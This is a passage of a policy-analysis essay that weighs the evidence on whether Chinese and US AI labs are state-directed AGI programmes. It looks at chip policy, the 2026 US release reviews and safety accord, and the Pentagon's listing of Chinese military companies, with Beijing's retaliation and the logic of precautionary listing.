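Government support for a lab is also hard to interpret. Officials back technology companies to create jobs, raise exports or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and a lab that wants AGI can help with all of these. Merely allowing a lab to pursue AGI is even weaker evidence of what a government intends. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. If allowing such projects showed that a government wanted AGI, about three dozen governments would want it.

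A government's tolerance of a lab's plans is somewhat stronger evidence of its intentions in China than in the United States, because Beijing has shown with Ant Group that it can stop a large company's plans within days. If Chinese leaders strongly objected to AGI research, Alibaba would probably not advertise it. But they may tolerate it because they want AGI, because they like what the research produces along the way, or because they think the talk of AGI is hype.

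A lab's ambition is therefore poor evidence of its government's intent. DeepSeek's founder would probably talk about AGI whether or not the party leadership had ever discussed it. Modest public goals shouldn't reassure anyone very much either, because a government with a secret programme would have good reason to keep its labs quiet.

### What Chinese labs want and what Beijing asks for

Among the well-known Chinese companies, DeepSeek looks most like a research project aimed at AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the problem was American restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has also presented AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point on the way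 to superintelligence.

A month earlier, the State Council, China's cabinet, had set out Beijing's own priorities in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus". It wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its examples include farm machinery, care for the elderly and public tenders. It wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for how widely people use AI, and a government could meet them without any lab coming close to AGI.

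The policy includes some things an AGI lab would want. The State Council promises support for new model architectures, more efficient training, AI chips and very large computing clusters. But it also calls for "multi-path technology exploration" rather than reliance on one method, and for computing power that is "accessible to all". A crash programme would more likely concentrate the best chips in one or two projects. Spreading them across the economy is a sensible way to raise adoption, but it is a slow way to reach AGI first.

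aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that many of the plan's formulations repeat "AI Plus" almost word for word. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts practical use across the economy ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

One addition to China's 15th Five-Year Plan was the pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium suggests the cautious verb "explore" may mean Beijing isn't convinced that the current approach, building ever larger models, is the only route. It may also mean officials don't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

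The phrase may not even mean AGI. In the comments on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The reader thought a better translation was "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a term that would cover a system that can do many kinds of task without matching people at all of them. Another comment was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans matter more because they usually affect officials' promotions. Both points are fair. The phrase has gained status, but translating it as "AGI" assumes part of the answer to what the government intends.

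MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan pledges "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Such strong language could suggest a crash programme, but it covers a whole group of technologies, and Trivium China places it in a section on technological self-reliance. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written before the plan's adoption, expected planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces. Those priorities would be odd if the government expected a single, very capable model to decide everything.

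Beijing's military aims are much clearer. Janes, the defence publisher, notes that the plan prioritises the PLA's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous systems. A government can want this very much without wanting AGI. China has announced this aim, so American analysts don't need to infer it from DeepSeek's ambitions.

### What Beijing directs

Beijing has intervened most visibly in the labs' choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. Repeated technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia's chips. In September, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding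 could use only domestic AI chips.

This counts against a crash programme, because a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would let its best lab use the best chips it could get. Beijing apparently accepted a delay at DeepSeek to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. But it might make the same choice if it were preparing for a long contest in which Washington could cut off supplies at any time. The pressure over chips is therefore weaker evidence against a patient state effort than against a hurried one.

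Officials seem to have interfered less in how the labs build their models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, discussed accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu had used large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. According to USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), Chinese leaders had not yet pressed the labs on training methods as they had on domestic hardware. If the accusations are right, Beijing has let these labs depend on American models despite its goal of self-reliance.

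The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. Although this advice looks more like what one would expect in a secret programme, a government could have both worries about valuable commercial technology. The advice therefore shows that Beijing considers these people important, but not what it wants them to build.

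Beijing also claims a say over who buys Chinese technology. In January 2026, its commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Manus made AI agents that ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing's concern extends well beyond labs that might build AGI. The United States also reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and few people would take such a review as a sign that Washington set the company's research goals.

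State money is plentiful but spread widely. Bank of China announced in January 2025 that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies across the AI industry. In "AI Plus", the State Council calls for more "patient capital" and better risk management of state investments in AI. Officials who expected AGI to decide the contest between great powers would probably worry less about investment losses.

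Together, these interventions are good evidence that Beijing can influence what labs buy, where their staff travel and who may own them. No public evidence shows that an official has told a lab to build AGI or set a date for it.

### How American plans look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst can quote both the American government and American labs publicly describing AI as a race with China. It would be hard to find equally blunt statements in Beijing. In its 2024 report, the same USCC advised Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the White House then put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative" to win. The paper also notes that OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei both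 say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

But the commission only gives advice, and Congress has not created the programme. The Action Plan deals mainly with regulation, data centres, adoption and exports, and leaves developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It also treats open-weight models as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards. In November 2026, the House committee chairs made a similar point about Chinese open-weight models, calling this a Chinese strategy of dependence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AGI race has begun, but this isn't independent support for Rendall's similar view, since both co-wrote the later paper.

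The Genesis Mission is not the Manhattan Project that the commission wanted, though the two are easy to confuse. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which also maintains America's nuclear warheads, runs it, and 24 organizations had signed up by December, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

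The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, then use AI on problems in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. This closely resembles the science part of "AI Plus", in which China's State Council asks for scientific AI models, better research platforms and shared datasets. A Chinese official who calls the Genesis Mission a crash programme for AGI would have to explain why that description doesn't also fit Beijing's policy. The department's nuclear work still gives China a reason to watch the mission closely, because better weapons science would matter even if nobody built AGI.

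### Washington's new hold on releases

Washington gained more influence over the labs in 2026, mostly because it feared what their models could do in cyberattacks. In his June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

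Here the influence ran in both directions. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls derailed a signing ceremony in May to which the White House had invited the labs' leaders. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the government directed the labs, it would have had little need to cut this voluntary request to 30 days.

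The administration was much less deferential ten days after signing the order, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reports that the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases.

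Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies are nominally free but must meet standards that officials devise in secret. That seems right for the two Anthropic models, but it is less clear that it applies to every lab. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved a release by OpenAI. A company might still ask for approval because of Anthropic's experience.

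The US government behaved more like a regulator worried about misuse than like the owner of a secret weapon. Its original order to exclude foreigners might lead an analyst in Beijing to conclude that Washington was keeping the best models for itself, but it quickly reversed the order, and Anthropic could sell both models around the world again from July 1. The power to stop a release is still a form of control, even over a technology that the government never asked anyone to build.

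### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name could easily mislead a foreign reader. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official American usage the phrase now also covers ordinary AI. A Chinese translator who doesn't know this could report that the American state and its biggest companies had jointly committed to superintelligence. An American who reads AGI into the Chinese five-year plan may be making a similar mistake.

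The leadership of the government's "Super Intelligence Force" might add to the alarm. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

The companies' promises are less dramatic. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Stan gives the deadlines that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December. By December 31, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By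 January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These commitments are meant to make AI development safer, and the companies will do most of the checking themselves. None of them gives the companies a research goal, money or computing power. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The terms are good evidence that Washington wants its labs to keep developing AI, but poor evidence that it has decided what they should work towards.

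### Signs of a state programme

Questions about money, computing power and authority are more useful than slogans because their answers would probably differ between a state programme and a company project that the state merely favours. The table shows the public evidence as of early December 2026.

| Sign | Expected in a state programme | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly the government | Founders, technology groups and state investors, in different mixes. *Unknown:* the full state share at each lab | Mostly private investors and customers |
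| Who allocates computing power? | The government reserves it for chosen projects | Companies buy their own, under pressure to use domestic chips. *Unknown:* whether any lab has a secret reserved supply | Companies buy or rent their own; the Genesis Mission uses government supercomputers for science |
| Who can stop a release? | The government, as owner or customer | Regulators, through security assessments and filing rules for public services | Companies decide in principle, but the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
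| Who sets research goals? | Officials, with deadlines | Mostly the labs, as far as outsiders can tell; the state sets adoption targets. *Unknown:* private instructions | Mostly the labs; the government sets goals for the Genesis Mission and its own contracts |
| What is classified? | The central research | *Unknown:* little public information about any secret work | The NSA's cyber tests and some military uses. *Unknown:* whether any secret project is training a frontier model |

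In both countries, the evidence looks more like company projects that the state favours than a state programme. The case is stronger for the United States, where outsiders can trace more of the money. The two countries' approaches to releases are more similar than their reputations suggest. China has standing rules for services offered to the public, while the United States has a voluntary process and has shown that it will use export controls when it is worried enough.

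Rendall and colleagues also note that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, which would be unlikely if the models were part of a secret project. A state could allow this while hiding a better model, but it would then need separate researchers and chips, or a lab willing to hold back its best work.

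Washington has become more secretive since Rendall's co-authors made the same point in 2025. The NSA's tests are classified, and in September 2026 a group of organizations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that members of Congress needed the framework to write their own rules. If members of Congress couldn't see it, an analyst in Beijing probably couldn't either, and might reasonably suspect that it contained more than cybersecurity tests.

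Analysts can investigate some of the unknowns. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that intelligence analysts track the electricity that Chinese data centres use, the effects of export controls and chip smuggling, and the most important researchers and organizations. A large training project would be hard to hide from all of this tracking. The paper also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before, so the tracking might correct exaggerated fears as well as confirm real ones. Electricity data could reveal an unexpectedly large computing cluster, but not who had ordered the work or whether the cluster was training an AGI model or running Alibaba's shopping services.

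## What happens when a government acts on the attribution

Governments often have to act before it is clear what a company does for its state. The Pentagon did so on June 8, 2026, when it expanded its list of Chinese military companies from 134 names to 188, according to Asia Times. The listing did not freeze assets or block exports. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), a commentary on the exchange that followed, notes that businesses had long treated the list mainly as a threat to a company's reputation.

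Two restrictions that took effect on June 30 gave the list more force. One bars the Pentagon from buying directly from listed companies and, from June 2027, from buying their products through other suppliers. The other is the lobbying law that Alibaba is challenging, which made lobbyists choose between working for listed companies and working for Pentagon contractors.

### Who left the listed companies

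O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* that all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, had withdrawn within weeks, but a source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba had fired them. Alibaba lost them while it was trying to get off the Defense Department's blacklist.

Moolenaar and Elise Stefanik, another Republican member of Congress, had urged the Pentagon to enforce the law strictly. In a letter that O'Keeffe quotes, they described the listed firms as "executing the military ambitions of the Chinese Communist Party". The Pentagon's two sentences about Alibaba's affiliations don't support that claim about control and intent.

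WuXi AppTec, the drug-services company, got about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from American customers and was building a $600 million plant in Delaware. It lost business after the listing, according to the August opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. One customer paused all dealings with WuXi, and two others ended or moved programmes, saying they needed to protect their government funding. A supplier stopped shipments, and an online marketplace for research services made WuXi's offerings almost impossible to buy.

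No law yet required any of this, but many of WuXi's customers hold federal contracts or grants and expected Congress's restrictions on listed biotechnology companies to reach them eventually. The details come from WuXi's executives, who needed to show serious losses, but the judge found their account convincing. He also thought customers who had moved their drug programmes elsewhere would probably never return, so the later delisting may have repaired little of the damage.

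Alibaba had much less to lose. Chelsey Tam, a Morningstar analyst quoted in Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026), said the company has a negligible presence in the United States, though the listing could still deter American investors and partners. The damage from a listing therefore depends more on how much business a company does with Americans than on how closely it works with the PLA, so a dedicated Chinese arms supplier with no American customers would lose little.

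### Whom Beijing chose

China retaliated on June 22. Its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 10 American companies. The ban also applies to anyone in a third country who passes on such goods from China. The finance ministry told government bodies to stop buying products made by 46 American companies, but exempted American-owned businesses operating in China.

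Most of the targets were arms makers. The 46 included several units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics, along with newer firms such as Anduril and Shield AI, which build autonomous military systems. The 10 included two drone makers, Red Cat and Teal, and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government prints both lists in full. Neither includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Palantir, although Palantir's targeting system had used Claude in the war with Iran.

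Beijing may count the labs as part of the American military even though it didn't punish them. The commerce ministry said, in its answer to a reporter's question (MOFCOM (2026)), that the companies it had chosen "are all military-related enterprises", but a government can think that of many companies it doesn't punish.

The labs sell little or nothing to Chinese agencies, so a procurement ban would not hurt them. That may be one reason Beijing left them out, but it cannot be the only one, because Beijing listed other companies it could barely harm. Lockheed Martin, for example, was hardly selling to those agencies either, and Geopolitechs points out that an American arms embargo dates from 1989. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, called the export ban's impact "quite symbolic" in Associated Press' *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat response* (2026).

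Caution better explains the choice. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that Beijing did not follow Washington in targeting consumer technology and biotechnology, perhaps to avoid a wider dispute. It adds that China had already sanctioned several of the targets over arms sales to Taiwan, so officials could reuse those names. Beijing also had an economic reason for restraint. Foreign direct investment fell 8.6 percent in the first five months of the year, according to Asia Times, and listing Google might have worried other foreign companies whose investment China wanted.

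The omission is therefore weak evidence about how Beijing classes the labs. Listing OpenAI beside Lockheed would have been a clear official statement that a lab with a Pentagon contract is a military company. Beijing may have left the labs out because it sees them as civilian, or because it sees them as military and is saving them for a later round.

Beijing's definition of a "military-related" company is also fairly broad. It covers MP Materials, which mines rare earths and has a contract to supply magnets to Apple. But the Pentagon is MP Materials' largest shareholder, as the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC notes, which makes the case for military ownership far stronger than the one the Pentagon made against WuXi.

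The response was still an escalation, because China had never before used a procurement ban against American companies. When the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in January 2025, Beijing protested but took no visible action. After the June 2026 listings, Geopolitechs put the chance of retaliation at only about 30 percent. The commentary describes the ban as a warning that firms outside defence could be next.

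That day the commerce ministry also issued new rules on supply-chain investigations, which the Shenzhen bulletin reproduces. The rules let the ministry investigate foreign companies that harm China's supply chains by breaking off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminating against them. It can then restrict those companies' trade and investment in China. In principle, an American drug company that dropped WuXi to protect its federal funding could lose business in China for doing so.

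### Does the label make itself true?

Listing a company may also change what it does. A firm that loses foreign customers, investors and chips has to replace them, and in China the most likely replacements are state customers, state funds and Huawei chips. It may then take military work that it would once have turned down, and so come to fit the government's description of it.

Alibaba's case shows how the incentive could work. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, Alibaba says in its complaint that its contracts and internal rules prohibit military use and that it has never held a licence for military production. If so, it presumably adopted the rules partly to keep American investors and partners. The rules are less useful for that purpose once the Pentagon lists the company anyway.

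Charles Sun makes a related argument about chips. He writes that private Chinese firms depend more on Huawei's processors and on the state's goodwill because American export controls have made Nvidia's hardware hard to get, and that winning PLA contracts is a visible way for them to prove their loyalty. His main example is 100 Trust, the small PLA contractor.

But Sun also says that the firms winning these contracts were on no American restricted list, so an American judgment about them in particular did not draw them to the PLA. Because the chip controls apply to the whole country, Sun's evidence bears on that policy and shows little about what listing does to a company. Beijing also issued guidelines in 2024 for phasing out American processors in government computers, according to CISTEC. Those guidelines would have led a company like 100 Trust to Huawei even without the chip controls.

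A better test compares companies before and after a government singled them out. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, has been in use long enough for a rough comparison.

iFlytek, the speech-recognition company, joined that list in October 2019. It already had close ties to the state. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2017 that iFlytek was helping China's Ministry of Public Security build a national database of voice recordings. Its partnership with Huawei to train large models on Chinese chips came after the listing. So did the 20 PLA contracts that its former subsidiary won in 2023 and 2024, but there is no comparable count from before 2019, so nobody can say whether military work increased.

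SenseTime, known for facial recognition, joined the list on the same day and also had police customers by then. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. The sale went ahead that month, and Chinese state-backed funds were among the largest buyers, which fits the argument. But systems for city governments, including surveillance, fell from nearly half of SenseTime's revenue in 2021 to about a tenth in 2023, while its generative AI business grew. Local governments were short of money, so the fall may have had little to do with US restrictions. Still, if the list was pushing SenseTime towards the state, the company should not have moved away from its state customers so quickly.

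The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the most recent of the three, in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernize China's military. By the end of March, Zhipu had announced funding from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. But it already had state-backed investors before the listing, and in January 2026 it was able to sell shares on the Hong Kong exchange. The PLA had also asked for Zhipu's models three months before the listing. At least the latest of the visits alleged by the House committees came after the listing, but that visit could just as easily reflect how good the models had become at cyber operations.

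These cases give some support to the argument's claims about suppliers and investors, but almost none to its claim about military customers, which is the one that would make the label true. Even the change of suppliers is hard to attribute to listing, since officials also encouraged DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List, to train on Huawei's chips. There are also only three cases, and no one knows what the companies would have done if Washington had left them alone.

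The same question arises for American labs that do no business in China. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, and Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. These were largely the companies' own choices, so neither lab was reacting to a Chinese judgment that it served the Pentagon. Losing much of the Chinese market did not make Google a willing military supplier. It withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, yet in 2018 it let a Pentagon contract lapse after its employees protested. Having no Chinese customers may still matter a little, because the lab doesn't have to worry about how a Pentagon contract will look in China.

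Outside AI, MP Materials fits the argument better. It used to send most of its output to China but stopped in April 2025, during the trade war. Three months later, the Pentagon agreed to become its largest shareholder. Beijing listed the company only after that, so the listing did not draw it closer to the Pentagon, though the trade war may have.

### The case for acting early

The best argument for acting early is that a government usually can't be certain until it is too late. By the time a company's secret work for the PLA becomes public, American customers may have built its products into systems they cannot easily replace. The Pentagon was slow to replace even Claude, an American product, and replacing a Chinese one during a crisis over Taiwan would be harder. On this view, a government should restrict a company while its products are still easy to replace, even if the company is probably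 innocent.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose that wrongly listing a harmless company costs 1, in any unit, and that failing to list one that really serves the PLA costs 9. Suppose also that a correct listing costs nothing and prevents all of the harm. If the probability that the company serves the PLA is *p*, listing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and leaving it off has an expected cost of 9*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 percent:

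threshold = cost of a wrong listing ÷ (cost of a wrong listing + cost of a missed threat) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10 percent

Suppose that missing a company that serves the PLA does nine times as much harm as listing a harmless one. Listing a company then does less expected harm than leaving it off whenever the chance that it serves the PLA is above 10 percent. If 100 companies each have a 15 percent chance, listing them all would do about 85 units of harm, because about 85 of them are harmless. Listing none would do about 135 units, because about 15 threats would go unanswered, so a careful official would list all 100.

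The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If listing prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. Listing could easily be that ineffective against small suppliers, since Sun warns that an owner can dissolve the company and continue with the same staff under a new name. Retaliation also makes wrong listings more harmful, and the events of June 22 suggest that officials should now allow for it. But as long as a missed threat is much worse than a wrong listing, the threshold will stay well below 50 percent.

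Even so, the official who lists those 100 companies has good reason to restrict each of them, but not to say that any particular one serves the PLA. Precaution can justify refusing to buy from a company, but it doesn't make the claim that the company serves the PLA more likely to be true. That claim would be false for 85 of the 100 companies, and at the 10 percent threshold it would be false nine times out of ten.

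The Pentagon's list both restricts companies and makes a claim about them, since its title calls each one a Chinese military company. This was partly deliberate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites a congressman, Andrew Ogles, who said in 2023 that the list was meant to "name and shame". Private customers leave listed companies partly because they take the name as a finding. If the Pentagon had told WuXi's customers only that the company had at least a one-in-ten chance of serving the PLA, some might have stayed. A defender could say that the name is useful because it makes customers leave before they become dependent. Congress could keep the procurement ban and give the list a more accurate name, such as a register of companies from which the Pentagon will not buy.

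Chinese readers also take the name as a finding. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told the Global Times that Washington was "fabricating fictitious military links" to hold back Chinese technology, as quoted in Asia Times. An official in Beijing who knows that a listed company does no military work could easily agree and look for a motive behind the false statement. But the Pentagon might have acted on a low probability that the company had military links and described it as a fact.

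Beijing could make the same calculation about OpenAI. If it decided that even a small chance of OpenAI working against China was too dangerous, it might restrict the company and call it an arm of the Pentagon. Officials in Washington would then have to guess whether Beijing believed the claim or was only being careful.
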